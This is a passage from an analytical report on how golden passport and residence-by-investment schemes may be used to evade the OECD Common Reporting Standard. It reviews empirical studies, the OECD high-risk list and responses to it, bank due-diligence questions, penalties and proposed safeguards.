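| Residence schemes, havens | 0.024 | +2%, not significant |
| Residence schemes, countries that are not havens | −0.273 | −24% |

Leaving out Cyprus changes nothing, so its banking crisis does not explain the result. The result depends more on Malta, without which the increase shrinks from 51 to 28 per cent. Without both European countries it is 23 per cent, with an interval from -3 to 56 per cent. None of these estimates differs significantly from the main one, as Langenmayr and Zyska point out, but with so few countries even a large difference might not be significant.

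Malta's large contribution matters because Malta is a financial centre in the European Union with many foreign-owned companies, so company deposits could easily have grown there for other reasons. A buyer of its passport also had to donate €650,000, invest another €150,000 and buy or rent a home, while Dominica required $100,000. Someone who only needed a document to show a bank would have little reason to pay the Maltese price, unless banks are much less likely to question an EU passport.

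The choice of haven makes less difference. When Langenmayr and Zyska leave out the ten havens one at a time, the increase stays between 40 and 58 per cent, so no single banking centre produces the result. Differences in when schemes start can distort such comparisons, but they found that 99 per cent of the estimate comes from comparing scheme countries with countries that never had one.

The regression has 48,600 observations, but only six countries in it ever sell passports, and the checks cannot remove this limitation. The main calculation treats Maltese deposits in Jersey and Maltese deposits in Guernsey as separate evidence, although a change in Malta would affect both. When Langenmayr and Zyska allow for this, the interval widens to between 11 and 105 per cent. The increase remains significant, although standard errors are unreliable with so few scheme countries.

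### A study that found only scattered evidence

Ahrens, Hakelberg and Rixen (2022) investigated the same suspicion in *A victim of regulatory arbitrage?* and concluded that this kind of avoidance was not yet widespread, though it seemed to be increasing. They also looked at anonymous trusts and shell companies, which hide who owns the money instead of changing the owner's apparent residence.

Their method was similar. They took countries whose citizenship or residence schemes the Tax Justice Network had rated as a high tax risk, and compared money coming from these countries with money coming from others. Besides BIS data on deposits, they used IMF data on portfolio investments, meaning holdings of foreign securities such as shares and bonds. This is an advantage because more offshore wealth is in securities than in bank deposits.

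*A victim of regulatory arbitrage?*, the EU Tax Observatory's summary of the study, reports that portfolio investments in the euro area from countries with citizenship or residence schemes increased by 16 per cent, with limited statistical significance. Investments from countries that offer shell companies and trusts increased by 22 per cent. There was no comparable increase in the dollar and pound markets, and no significant effect on bank deposits in any of the three markets.

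One study finds that deposits increased by about half, while the other finds no increase. Langenmayr and Zyska give three reasons that together explain most of this difference.

Ahrens and colleagues grouped more than forty citizenship and residence schemes together. Langenmayr and Zyska found an effect for six citizenship schemes and none for residence schemes. If six schemes out of forty had a coefficient of 0.41 and the others had zero, the average would be about 0.06, or 6 per cent. A study of national totals would probably miss an effect that small.

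The two studies also covered different places. Ahrens and colleagues examined twelve major financial markets, where the authorities may tax investment income before it reaches the investor, so hiding the investor's residence saves less tax there than in Jersey or Macao. Langenmayr and Zyska found no effect outside the havens either, so the two results for deposits are broadly compatible.

The last reason is timing, and here the case for Langenmayr and Zyska is weaker. They compare deposits before and after a country starts to sell passports. Ahrens and colleagues compare the years before and after 2014, when the OECD adopted the CRS, regardless of when a scheme began. A scheme that opened long before the CRS should still attract new evaders once exchange becomes automatic. 2014 is therefore more relevant than a scheme's launch date to the narrower question of whether people use these documents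 to avoid the CRS, although countries didn't start exchanging information under it until 2017.

A better test would combine the two designs by checking whether haven deposits from countries that already had citizenship schemes jumped when each haven began to collect CRS data. Havens started in different years, so an increase that followed each haven's start date would be hard to explain by Maltese companies or the Cypriot crisis.

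### Foreign investments in the IMF study

Clerides and colleagues tested whether residents of countries with schemes hold more foreign securities. They used data for 74 countries and counted citizenship and residence schemes together.

When the regression compares each country with itself before and after it had a scheme, the estimated effect on its foreign portfolio is a decrease of 3 per cent, which is not significant. Countries with a scheme had foreign portfolios about 60 per cent larger than similar countries without one, but they evidently tended to have large portfolios before adopting it, perhaps because many of them are financial centres.

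The study's results for high-risk schemes don't fit the idea that people use them for evasion. Countries with schemes on the OECD's list had smaller foreign portfolios than other countries, whereas evasion should make them larger. The difference disappears when each country is compared with itself over time, so it probably reflects other characteristics of those countries.

One result that does hold up is that residents' foreign portfolios grew after their country approved more golden visas relative to its population, by about 36 per cent for one additional approval per thousand inhabitants. Clerides and colleagues suggest that whether a scheme exists is too crude a measure, since some schemes have hardly any customers.

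This is not necessarily evasion. When a rich person really moves to Malta, their portfolio then counts as Maltese. Approval figures are also missing for some countries, and a few places can dominate the data. In the same paper's analysis of house prices, the approvals measure produced a puzzling result that disappeared when Clerides and colleagues left out Malta and Cyprus.

The IMF result and the deposit study can both be right, because a few thousand people with accounts in Jersey and Macao would barely affect the securities holdings of 74 countries. But the IMF result is evidence against the idea that golden passports and visas in general have moved large amounts of wealth.

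### Looking for individual cases

National totals cannot prove that a particular bank sent a report to the wrong country. Proof would have to come from a court case, leaked bank records or a tax authority's investigation that connects a bought document to a false self-certification and an actual CRS report.

The OECD has said it has evidence that people were using the schemes to circumvent CRS reporting, according to Out-Law's *OECD issues guidance on 'golden passport' tax abuse*, a law firm's news report. IFC Review's *OECD addresses tax transparency risks linked to citizenship and residence by investment* reports that part of the OECD's information came from outsiders who used its CRS Loophole Disclosure Facility, a channel for reporting ways around the standard. Such tips can alert officials to a method early, but they don't show how many people use it.

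Interviews give more direct evidence about individual users, but neither Surak's interviews with buyers nor the Singapore laundering case includes a CRS report that can be traced from a bank to the wrong tax authority. Surak describes empirical work on the misuse of these schemes as limited.

The use of these schemes to avoid CRS reporting could be common even if few cases are public. When a scheme works, the home country never receives the report and has nothing to investigate. Governments must also keep the CRS data they exchange confidential, so a tax authority that uncovers a false residence may settle the matter without publishing anything. In 2026 Christians and Haslehner still called the link between purchased citizenship and tax enforcement "understudied".

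Leaked records avoid some of these problems because they include customers whom no authority has caught. Bomare and Collin (2025), in *When Bankers Become Informants*, used account data from a bank in the Isle of Man with many customers in countries that exchange information automatically. They found that the rules freed the bank from reviewing and reporting 81 per cent of the wealth that belonged to tax residents of participating countries, because the duty passed to smaller entities. This is the largest gap they report, and it is unrelated to passports. Even perfect checks on where customers live would have improved this bank's own reports on only the remaining 19 per cent.

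## The OECD's list of high-risk schemes and how states responded

In February 2018 the OECD gave the public a month to submit evidence that people were using golden passports and visas to avoid the CRS. It accepted in its consultation paper, *Preventing Abuse of Residence by Investment Schemes to Circumvent the CRS* (2018), that the schemes offer no legal way out of reporting, but it was worried about what buyers told their banks.

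The paper describes two hypothetical customers. X shows a foreign bank a genuine tax residence certificate and does not mention his home country, much as the French woman could with her Cypriot certificate. Y, who already has an account abroad, buys a €500,000 house in the bank's country and uses his new residence permit and utility bills to pass as a local customer. Surak later judged Y's method the most effective.

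### From a broad draft to two tests

The consultation paper also set out how the OECD meant to recognise a risky scheme. It looked at three things:

- whether buyers had to spend much time in the country, and whether anyone checked
- whether the country had low taxes, exempted foreign income, gave investors a special tax regime or did not receive CRS data
- whether there were safeguards, such as telling the buyer's home country or marking the tax residence certificate

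A scheme counted as particularly risky if it did badly on "one or more" of these. Read literally, that test would have included a high-tax country's scheme if it did not require investors to spend time there.

The OECD then reviewed more than 100 schemes and published its list on 16 October 2018, using a narrower definition. According to the OECD's *Residence/Citizenship by investment schemes*, the web page that carries the list, a scheme is potentially high-risk only if it meets both of these tests:

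- it gives access to an income tax rate below 10 per cent on offshore financial assets
- it does not require at least 90 days' presence in the country

The reasoning is that most people who want to avoid the CRS don't want to pay tax in the new country either, and are unwilling to leave home.

St Lucia's scheme, which the French woman used, meets both tests. Langenmayr and Zyska found no residence requirement, and St Lucia does not tax her interest as long as she stays away. Türkiye also sells citizenship, but the OECD did not list its scheme. Clerides and colleagues class Türkiye among the high-tax sellers, so its scheme fails the tax test however little time buyers spend in the country.

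The final tests leave out several items from the draft, including the safeguards and whether the country receives CRS data. The second omission is strange, because a country that refuses the data is especially useful to an evader. The OECD knew about this problem, since Pascal Saint-Amans, who ran its tax centre at the time, described it in IFC Review in 2019. Most countries that decline the data probably have low taxes anyway, so the tax test would catch many of them, but it doesn't distinguish them from low-tax countries that receive the reports.

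The review also covered only jurisdictions that had committed to the CRS. Saint-Amans wrote that the OECD intended to extend it to others.

### Why the list shrank

Some accounts of the original list give 21 jurisdictions and others give 20, because the OECD changed the list a day after publishing it. The press release that the OECD (2018) issued on 16 October lists 21, including Monaco. The OECD removed Monaco the next day, and the amended release, which Austaxpolicy reproduced, lists 20. The number of schemes also differs by one. TaxConnections' *OECD Reports Countries With Citizenship Schemes* reproduces the first table, which has 36 schemes, including one in Monaco, and Austaxpolicy counts 35.

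| Date | Jurisdictions | Schemes | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2018 | 21 | 36 | First publication |
| 17 October 2018 | 20 | 35 | Monaco left |
| 22 October 2018 | 17 | 31 | Colombia, Mauritius and Montserrat had left |
| Probably by 2019 | 15 | 25 | Malaysia and Qatar had left; three others had one scheme fewer |
| June 2026 | 13 | Not known | The Tax Justice Network's count, without names |

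Sources give three explanations for Monaco's removal from the list. WIC News' *Basis for OECD "High-Risk" List for CRS Unclear*, an article from a Caribbean news site, quotes the OECD as saying that Monaco had supplied further information, which confirmed that it notifies every country where an applicant is already resident about the application. The Gouvernement Princier de Monaco's press release *OECD* (2018) says instead that Monaco's laws contain no procedure for obtaining residence in exchange for money. In 2026 the Tax Justice Network attributed the removal to Monaco's requirement of 90 days' presence. The OECD's own statement is the best evidence of why it acted, although the other two explanations could also be true. If Monaco does require 90 days' presence, it should never have been on the list.

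The OECD removed Montserrat, a British territory in the Caribbean, from its list because hardly anybody had used the territory's scheme. Montserrat's premier told the legislature that only 11 people had obtained residence up to 2014 and that his government had approved no applications since, according to Discover MNI's *Montserrat Removed from OECD List of Potentially High Risk Schemes*.

The reasons for removing Colombia and Mauritius are unknown. Hollenstein (2018), in *OECD clamps down on tax residence schemes*, a note for clients of the accounting firm PwC, wrote that the jurisdictions removed had taken "sufficient action". They could hardly have reformed their immigration laws in six days, and more likely sent the OECD facts it lacked when it published the list, as Monaco and Montserrat did. The Tax Justice Network complained in November 2018 that the OECD had published no reasons for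 the removals, and suspected that countries could lobby their way off the list. Poor preparation by the OECD would also explain the speed of the removals, and outsiders cannot determine whether lobbying or poor preparation was the cause without published reasons.

Panama got a partial exemption by changing its documents. Tax Journal (2018) reported that Panama had promised to mark the documents it issues under three investor permits. Identity cards for people who invest in reforestation, for example, carry the code "PRP-FOR". The OECD now treats only the coded cards as high-risk, so banks have no reason to suspect everyone who lives in Panama. Langenmayr and Zyska's proposal to put a letter in the numbers of purchased passports is similar.

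Monaco's notifications and Panama's codes both correspond to safeguards in the February consultation paper. The OECD left those safeguards out of the two published tests but evidently still considered them when a government contacted it.

A later, undated version of the OECD's page lists 22 schemes in 14 jurisdictions, with Panama's three permits in a separate table. The total of 25 matches the number Saint-Amans gave in 2019, so this version probably dates from about then. Malaysia and Qatar are no longer listed. St Kitts and Nevis, the Seychelles and the Turks and Caicos Islands have each lost one scheme and kept at least one other. The page gives no reasons for these deletions, but WIC News reported that St Kitts and Nevis had no active residence scheme, which may explain that one.

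Every scheme in this version was already in the first table, so until then the OECD had only removed schemes. According to the Tax Justice Network, the number of jurisdictions on the list had fallen to 13 by June 2026. If the OECD added none in the meantime, it had removed one or two more, depending on whether the Network counts Panama.

### Monaco, Cyprus and the Tax Justice Network's own list

The Tax Justice Network had published its own list of 56 jurisdictions in March 2018, while the OECD was still consulting. The list appears in an annex to the report by Knobel and Heitmüller. After the OECD published its much shorter list, the Network objected that more than 30 jurisdictions were missing, including the Cayman Islands, Belize, Costa Rica and Samoa.

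The Network has since adopted a stricter definition, under which it found 21 high-risk jurisdictions in June 2026. The OECD's first list also had 21, but this is a coincidence. Although the two methods look similar, they classify Monaco and Cyprus differently.

| | OECD | Tax Justice Network |
|---|---|---|
| Presence test | The scheme requires less than 90 days | The scheme requires less than 183 days |
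| Tax test | A rate below 10 per cent on offshore financial assets | No personal income tax, or the country chooses not to receive CRS data |
| Monaco: no income tax, 90 days required | Not high-risk | High-risk |
| Cyprus: income tax with important exemptions | High-risk | Less risky |

The Network has the better argument on physical presence. Someone who spends 90 days a year in Monaco can spend the other nine months in Munich, and would then normally still be tax resident in Germany. Spending 90 days away is inconvenient for an evader, but it is hardly the change of life that the OECD has in mind.

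The OECD's tax test is better suited to a case like Cyprus. An evader with interest and dividends abroad cares about the tax on that income, whether or not the country also taxes wages. The Network's test checks only whether an income tax exists, so it can miss a country that exempts exactly the income the evader wants to hide. The Network records such exemptions elsewhere in its scoring, but they don't put a country in its highest-risk group.

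The Network's definition also includes the refusal to receive data, a criterion the OECD dropped. This criterion is the reason for the two newest entries, Kuwait and Nauru. Kuwait recently started to offer residence, and Nauru started to sell citizenship.

Neither set of tests takes into account whether a jurisdiction notifies the buyer's home country, the safeguard that led the OECD to remove Monaco from its list. Saint-Amans thought notification would remove the risk, because the home tax authority could then make sure its taxpayer declares foreign income. He wrote in 2019 that several jurisdictions were introducing it.

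The Network illustrated a gap with an imagined German resident, Otto Müller, who buys a residence certificate from St Kitts and uses it to open an account in Switzerland. Even if St Kitts tells Germany about the certificate, the Swiss bank doesn't know that Otto may still live in Germany, and its report still goes to St Kitts. The Network therefore wants the selling country to forward any bank data it receives about its buyers. Otherwise, Germany learns Otto's name but not that he has an account. The name gives the tax office a reason to question him and perhaps to send a request abroad, but the office would have to do this case by case, as it did before the CRS.

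### Objections from the industry and from listed states

The Investment Migration Council (2018), a Geneva association that represents firms and governments in the business, responded a week after the list came out. It accepted that nobody should use the schemes to avoid the CRS, but thought the OECD was wrong to focus on them.

The Council's main argument was that few people obtain citizenship by investment. European countries granted about 800 citizenships a year this way, while the EU's member states granted nearly a million for other reasons, such as ancestry, marriage or long residence. The Council maintained that people could misuse any of these routes in the same way. But most people who become citizens after years in a country do live there, so they are telling the truth when they give it to a bank as their country of residence. A scheme without a residence requirement is unusual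 because it supplies passports to people who don't intend to move.

The Council also wrote that tax is not an issue for most buyers, because they either move completely or do not change their tax residence at all. The second group is the one that worries the OECD, because only a buyer who is still tax resident in France, for example, could mislead a bank by leaving France out. Most of these buyers may well be honest, but their unchanged tax residence is not evidence that they are.

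The Council had a stronger case on evidence. It asked for data on how often people misused the schemes and how far tips to the OECD's disclosure facility had influenced the choice of countries. The OECD had cited information from the market and the facility without giving numbers. The Council's own evidence was no better. One of its founding members had reviewed clients' reasons for buying and found that 22 per cent wanted easier travel, 20 per cent better careers and 19 per cent security, with no meaningful sign of CRS avoidance. But a client who planned to deceive a bank would be unlikely to tell the firm arranging the passport.

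The Council also accused the OECD of bias, arguing that the United Kingdom, Spain, Belgium, Italy and Canada would qualify under the OECD's standards because each had low or no tax on some foreign income. WIC News set out this argument in detail for Britain, which at the time gave residence to people who invested £2 million. Residents whose permanent home was legally elsewhere could choose to have their foreign income taxed in Britain only if they brought it into the country. Such an investor could pay no tax on offshore interest, so Britain seems to have met the tax test. It is less clear whether Britain met the presence test, and the OECD did not publish its assessment.

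Critics also asked why the list omitted the American investor visa, known as EB-5. The OECD reviewed only schemes in jurisdictions committed to the CRS, which the United States is not. The United States also taxes its residents on their worldwide income, so the visa would not have met the tax test for inclusion.

Dominica's defenders pointed to the documents its investors receive. According to WIC News, investors get a certificate of naturalisation, which they can use to apply for a passport, and neither document mentions tax residence. To get one that does, they would have to spend more than 180 days a year on the island. The article also describes background checks by government staff and outside firms, for which the main applicant pays about $7,500.

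The first part is correct and would be a sufficient answer if every bank insisted on proof of tax residence, but many have accepted a passport and a ticked box. The background checks don't address the OECD's concern about avoidance of the Common Reporting Standard. They can reveal a criminal record or a sanctions listing, but a French dentist with an undeclared account may have neither.

The OECD replied to the press coverage on 17 October 2018, saying that the list's "sole objective" was to help banks identify customers who might misuse the schemes. Officials in Barbados and the Bahamas quoted the OECD as calling the word "blacklist" "completely inaccurate". Saint-Amans said in 2019 that the OECD did not mean to insult anyone or to question whether the programmes were legitimate. The listing carries no sanctions against a country and only leads banks to look harder at customers who claim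 to live there, but a government that sells passports may still lose business. In its 2018 reply, the OECD did not address the Council's requests for data and for published conditions for leaving the list.

The Council proposed to apply extra scrutiny to customers instead of countries. Under one version, banks would treat customers as high-risk if they relied on a document less than three years old, whichever country issued it, and would find out whether they were still tax resident elsewhere. This would cover the Singaporean work permits and Emirati company visas that a list of investment schemes can miss. It would also inconvenience many ordinary immigrants, and an evader could avoid it by buying the passport early.

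At least one listed state has since adopted the OECD's view of its own citizenship scheme. The St Kitts and Nevis Inland Revenue Department's *CRS Guidance 2025* (2025) calls the scheme legitimate, but warns local banks that "citizenship does not equal tax residence". It describes customers who use purchased citizenship to claim that nobody needs to report them, or who move assets into new companies and trusts once they have it. For information on risky schemes, it refers banks to the OECD's website, which has listed St Kitts and Nevis since 2018. The guidance protects other countries from misuse of accounts in St Kitts and Nevis, but it does not cover banks elsewhere, such as a Swiss bank whose customer presents a Kittitian passport.

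### Closures, court rulings and visa bans

The OECD's list did not close the best-known schemes. In November 2018 the Tax Justice Network reported that Cyprus was asking for a quick way off the list, like the one Monaco had found, but Cyprus went on selling passports for two more years. In October 2020 Al Jazeera broadcast secret recordings in which senior Cypriot politicians offered to help a fictitious Chinese investor with a criminal conviction. The government announced the next day that it would end the scheme, and Langenmayr and Zyska date the closure to the end of that year. Cyprus kept its golden visa, and in June 2026 the Network still described it as being on the OECD's high-risk list.

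In 2020, Malta replaced the programme on the OECD's list with a new one. The European Commission took Malta to court over the new programme, and in April 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled in *Commission v Malta* that it was illegal. Maltese citizens are also EU citizens, with the right to live in any member state, and the court held that a member state may not in effect sell this status for a fixed payment or investment. Advocate General Collins, one of the court's advisers, had recommended the opposite, arguing that EU law does not require a genuine link between a state and its citizens. Malta repealed the investment route in summer 2025.

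The ruling did not depend on tax, so a higher Maltese tax rate would not have saved the scheme. The ruling does not affect the sale of residence permits, in Malta or elsewhere.

Pressure on countries outside the EU has come mainly through visas. The EU began to suspend visa-free travel for citizens of Vanuatu in 2022 and ended it in December 2024, because it considered the checks on passport buyers too weak. Britain began requiring visas from citizens of Dominica and Vanuatu in July 2023. Its home secretary told Parliament that the two countries had granted citizenship to people known to pose a risk to the United Kingdom. Since the end of 2025, EU rules have also allowed the suspension of visa-free travel for countries that sell citizenship to people without a genuine link to them. In December 2025, a US presidential proclamation restricted visas for citizens of Antigua and Barbuda and of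 Dominica from January 2026, citing the sale of citizenship without residence.

These governments want to know who is crossing their borders. The OECD and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, address the same concern in *Misuse of Citizenship and Residency by Investment Programmes* (2023), which covers criminals who use the schemes to launder money or move more freely. The Tax Justice Network also cites a recent United Nations study, according to which criminal groups in Southeast Asia increasingly use the region's citizenship schemes to get around law enforcement.

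*Citizenship by Investment, Residency by Investment and Money Laundering* (2024), a paper for a conference in the Bahamas, criticises the FATF and OECD report for leaving out other routes to citizenship or residence that have similar weaknesses. The Investment Migration Council had made much the same complaint about the list in 2018, although it had an obvious interest in drawing attention elsewhere.

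The tax problem and the security problem need different remedies. Better background checks keep out a wanted fraudster but not a tax evader whom nobody is looking for. Telling Germany about Otto Müller's new certificate helps the German tax office, but it does not help a border guard find out whether a passport holder has changed his name. So even a perfect tax safeguard would not satisfy the governments that now restrict visas.

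Visa restrictions may still reduce tax evasion by accident. In the earlier example, a buyer who valued easier travel at $70,000 needed at least $178,000 a year in capital income for the passport to pay off. If a visa ban removes that travel value, the threshold goes back up to $593,000. The passport would work just as well at the bank, but fewer evaders would find it worth the price. The selling country could respond by charging less.

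Dominica has good reason to keep selling passports. The Tax Justice Network cites reports that the sales have brought in up to a third of the country's gross domestic product in recent years. Although some countries have abolished their schemes, more have introduced new ones, which is why the Network's count of jurisdictions with lax rules rose from 73 to 81 between 2021 and 2026. Namibia, Nauru and Rwanda are among the countries that introduced schemes for the first time.

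This figure counts jurisdictions, so a country that stops selling passports but still sells residence, as Cyprus did, can remain in it. Not all 81 are useful for avoiding the CRS, since only 21 combine lax rules with either no income tax or a refusal to receive data. The Network also found no significant change since 2021 in the number of countries with an incomplete income tax or none. Much of the growth may therefore be in countries whose passports or residence documents would be of little use to an evader.

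## What banks must ask customers who hold documents from a listed scheme

A bank may not rely on a self-certification that it has reason to think is wrong, and the OECD says banks must take its list into account when they decide whether they have such a reason. If the French woman names St Lucia as her only country of tax residence, her bank in the Cayman Islands should therefore consider that St Lucia's scheme is on the list.

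The list gives the bank a reason to ask more questions when a customer says she lives in St Lucia, but it doesn't by itself show that her statement is false, because many people who say this do live there.

### The four questions

In the guidance that accompanies the list, the OECD suggests four questions for such a customer:

1. Did you get your right of residence through an investment scheme?
2. Do you have the right to live in any other country?
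3. Did you spend more than 90 days in any other country last year?
4. In which countries did you file income tax returns last year?

The first question separates buyers from people who have St Lucian parents or married a St Lucian. The second should lead the French woman to mention France, since French citizens can always live there. Every innocent dual citizen will also answer yes to the second question, so the bank mostly learns from it which country to ask about next.

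The third question comes closest to establishing where she lives, although 90 days in France would not alone prove she is tax resident there. It misses people who divide the year between five or six countries, and people whose home or family makes them tax resident in a country they seldom visit.

The fourth question is probably the most useful, because a tax authority has a record of the true answer and the bank can ask for a copy of the return. Someone who hides interest from France may well declare a salary or pension there, so an honest answer would name France. But people who live in a country without an income tax may have no return to file, so "nowhere" can also be a true answer.

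If the answers suggest that the customer is tax resident in France, and she neither corrects her self-certification nor explains the conflict, the bank uses the information in its own files to decide where to report. Under the amended CRS, it must also flag the account as lacking a valid self-certification. HMRC's *Reportable Information* tells British banks to do this by entering "false" in the field for a valid self-certification. The flag may not help France, because if the only address on file is in St Lucia, the report will probably go there.

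### What the 2023 amendments changed

In 2018 the OECD wrote only that banks "may consider" asking these questions. Saint-Amans explained in IFC Review that the guidance did not change what the CRS required of banks. Hollenstein pointed out that it was not part of any country's CRS legislation.

The OECD's commentary, as amended in 2023, is firmer. If a bank doubts a customer's tax residence because the customer claims to live in a country with a high-risk scheme, it should not rely on the self-certification until it has taken further steps, including asking more questions. The commentary gives the same four questions as examples and now also mentions documents to support the answers.

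This lowers the threshold a little, because the bank now needs only a doubt to put the statement on hold. But the commentary does not specify whether naming a listed country is enough to create a doubt, and neither does HMRC's *Due Diligence*, which gives British banks much the same instruction. A bank that would rather not ask could therefore conclude that it has no doubts because the customer's file is in order.

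The end of the tie-breaker option also affects people with genuine tax residence certificates. When a bank documents a customer with a Cypriot certificate under the amended rules, she can no longer cite a tax treaty to justify leaving France out of her declared tax residences.

The EU adopted the amendments through the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive (EU) 2023/2226* (2023), known as DAC8. Under the directive, member states are to use the OECD commentary as a source of "illustration or interpretation", so its passage on investment schemes guides EU banks but is not one of the directive's own rules. Member states had to apply DAC8 from 1 January 2026, according to the European Commission's *DAC8*. Mondaq's *Law transposing DAC8 adopted by Luxembourg Parliament* reports that Luxembourg, a major banking centre, passed its law only on 19 March, with effect from January.

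Most of the dates below for other financial centres come from Terry's *CRS 2.0 and CARF* (2026). The Swiss date comes from Bloomberg Tax's *Switzerland Gazettes Provisional Application Date of Addendum to MCAA-AEOI* (2025), and the Emirati date comes from PwC's *UAE Ministry of Finance announces amendments to the Common Reporting Standard* (2025).

| Place | Start of the amended CRS |
|---|---|
| EU, United Kingdom, Jersey, Guernsey, Isle of Man, Cayman Islands | 1 January 2026 |
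| Switzerland | 1 January 2026, when it began to apply the new exchange agreement provisionally |
| Bahamas | Expected in 2026, but without confirmed legislation in July |
| United Arab Emirates | By 2027 |
| Singapore | Probably 2027 |
| Hong Kong | 1 January 2028, under a bill that was still before the legislature in July 2026 |

Until the later dates, banks in Singapore and Hong Kong can still work from the softer wording of 2018.

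### Two customers, one honest and one not

Marc, a fictional Belgian consultant, opens an account in Jersey in May 2026. He has bought a flat in Dubai and holds an Emirati golden visa. He gives the Dubai address and names the UAE as his only country of tax residence, because the agent who sold him the flat told him that the visa determined his tax residence.

The French woman opens her account in the Cayman Islands in the same month. She is better prepared than in the earlier example, with a small rented flat in St Lucia, an electricity bill in her name and a St Lucian tax number, but she still lives in Lyon.

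| Question | Marc | The French woman |
|---|---|---|
| Residence through a scheme? | Yes | Yes |
| Right to live elsewhere? | Yes, in Belgium | Yes, in France, "where I used to live" |
| More than 90 days elsewhere last year? | Yes, about 200 in Belgium | No (a lie) |
| Tax returns last year? | Belgium | None (a lie) |

Marc's last two answers conflict with his form. The Jersey bank asks for his Belgian tax assessment, and he realises his mistake. He signs a new self-certification listing Belgium and his Belgian tax number, and Belgium receives the report.

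He could have given the same answers if he had really left Belgium in December, because the questions about days and tax returns cover the previous year. Belgium might then no longer be his tax residence, and the bank would want evidence of the move, such as proof that he had given up his Belgian home.

The French woman's answers are consistent and explain the birthplace in her passport. She admits the purchase and her French citizenship, which the bank could discover anyway, and lies about the two things it can't easily check. A careful bank would ask her to prove that she left France. But according to the OECD's *CRS-related Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), a bank does not have to perform a legal analysis of a customer's tax residence. The Hong Kong government likewise assured the Hong Kong Legislative Council (2016) that banks need not investigate it. If the Cayman bank accepts her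 lease and electricity bill, the report goes to St Lucia.

The questions therefore work best on people who are mistaken or have not prepared their story. But after answering them, the French woman can no longer say that she misunderstood a box about tax residence, because she has told the bank plainly that she spent less than 90 days in France and filed no return there.

### What a false statement costs

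Penalties often depend on the customer's state of mind. In Britain, a customer who deliberately or carelessly fails to give a valid self-certification faces a penalty of up to £300, according to HMRC's *Penalties for Failure to Provide a Valid Self-Certification*. In Hong Kong, it is an offence to knowingly or recklessly make a materially false statement on a self-certification, and the Inland Revenue Department gives the fine as HK$10,000 (about US$1,300).

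These sums would hardly deter someone who has paid $100,000 for a passport. In the earlier example, an evader with $593,000 of capital income paid about $222,000 for a single year when caught. Almost all of the deterrence has to come from the country that is owed the tax, and that country first has to learn about the account.

Banks also risk little for each customer. *The International Tax Compliance (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) set a maximum penalty of £300 for each person from whom a British bank fails to obtain a required valid self-certification, and £100 for other failures in its checks. A bank that failed to obtain valid self-certifications from 1,000 customers could owe £300,000, so a faulty procedure is a bigger risk than one doubtful customer. A bank can also owe up to £100 per person for sending HMRC a wrong report, but only if it acted deliberately or carelessly, or found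 the error later and did not take reasonable steps to tell HMRC. A bank that asked sensible questions and believed the French woman's lies would probably owe nothing.

Hong Kong is harsher towards banks that take part in the deception, with fines of up to HK$50,000 and prison terms of up to three years for intent to defraud, according to its Inland Revenue Department. Enforcement may also be getting stricter elsewhere. Terry describes a strong focus on it in Guernsey and the United Kingdom, including audits in the United Kingdom.

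### Customers who never get the questions

The OECD's test starts with the country where the customer claims to live. Someone with a Dominican passport may get the questions if they claim to live in Dominica, but might not if they have a Singaporean work permit and address. The special guidance also doesn't cover residence documents from Monaco or Kuwait, neither of which was on the OECD's published lists after Monaco's removal. The ordinary reasonableness test still applies to these customers, and banks are free to ask them the same questions.

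If a customer claims to live in the bank's own country, the OECD allows the bank to ask whether that country is the customer's only tax residence and to continue only if the answer is no. This is convenient for the great majority of customers, who live where they bank. It also allows someone using a local residence permit in the way Surak describes to avoid further questions by answering yes.

Some banks go further than the OECD asks. *Common Reporting Standard (CRS) Due Diligence for Citizenship / Residency by Investment* (2026), a form from Russia's Rencap Bank, is for every new customer who names one of 17 jurisdictions as a tax residence, even if the bank has no doubts. The 17 include Montenegro and Türkiye, which were not on the OECD's original list.

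But the form also makes the questions easier to evade. It reduces all four to yes or no, including the one about tax returns, which the OECD wrote as an open-ended question. A customer who ticks "no" four times has nothing more to answer. One who ticks "yes" must list any countries missing from the self-certification, and then either correct the self-certification or explain why they are no longer tax resident in those countries. The form itself doesn't ask for any documents.

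A bank that checks more thoroughly than its competitors can lose business. If it asks a wealthy customer for French tax papers, the customer can go to a competitor that accepts a passport and an electricity bill, and the bank loses the fees. Any tax recovered because of the bank's questions goes to France.

HMRC estimates in *Tax administration* (2025) that complying with Britain's whole package of CRS changes will cost businesses £107 million at the start and £0.3 million a year after that, and that the package will have a negligible effect on public revenue. Most of the cost is unrelated to golden passports, since the package also includes new rules on registration and electronic money.

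### Marking the passport or telling the home country

Panama's coded identity cards help banks question the right customers without casting suspicion on the country's other residents. This gives governments some reason to mark their documents.

A country that mainly sells passports has less reason to mark them. Border officials can read the mark as well as bankers can, and buyers who want easier travel would pay less for a passport that attracts attention. Such countries would therefore probably need outside pressure to adopt Langenmayr and Zyska's proposal for an extra letter in the passport number.

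A mark on the passport would also have made no difference to the French woman's second application, because she admitted buying her citizenship. A mark exposes people who deny the purchase and alerts banks that would not have asked, but it does not show where the holder lives. The OECD's 2018 consultation paper mentioned marking tax residence certificates, which would be more useful because a bank has more reason to trust a certificate than a passport.

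Notifying the home country does not depend on the bank, and several jurisdictions had already committed to it when the OECD (2018) published its list.

St Lucia could notify France only if it knew that the buyer came from there, and the easiest way to find out is to ask her. If she already had an Emirati visa, she could apply as a resident of Dubai, and the notice would go to the UAE. Background checks might reveal that she came from France, but St Lucia would have to look for a tax residence as well as a criminal record.

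Like the Tax Justice Network, Langenmayr and Zyska want the selling country to forward tax information as well. They limit this on Austaxpolicy to cases where the country does not tax the new citizen's capital gains. This is the most promising of these proposals, because St Lucia already receives the Cayman bank's report and would only need to forward it. But the country would undermine its own sales, and a seller that declined to receive CRS data would have no report to forward.

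Within the EU, DAC8 requires member states to exchange advance rulings on whether a person is tax resident in the country issuing the ruling. If Cyprus gave the French woman such a ruling, France should learn of it without having to ask. But an ordinary residence certificate is not necessarily a ruling, and the directive does not bind St Lucia.

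## Which arrangements the 2018 disclosure rules cover

The French woman's bank can only ask why she bought a passport, but the firm that sold it to her may already know. The OECD's 2018 mandatory disclosure rules (MDR) are meant to give tax authorities this knowledge. In countries that adopt the rules, people who design, sell or help with ways around the CRS must report these arrangements to the tax authority, which can pass the information to the customer's country of tax residence.

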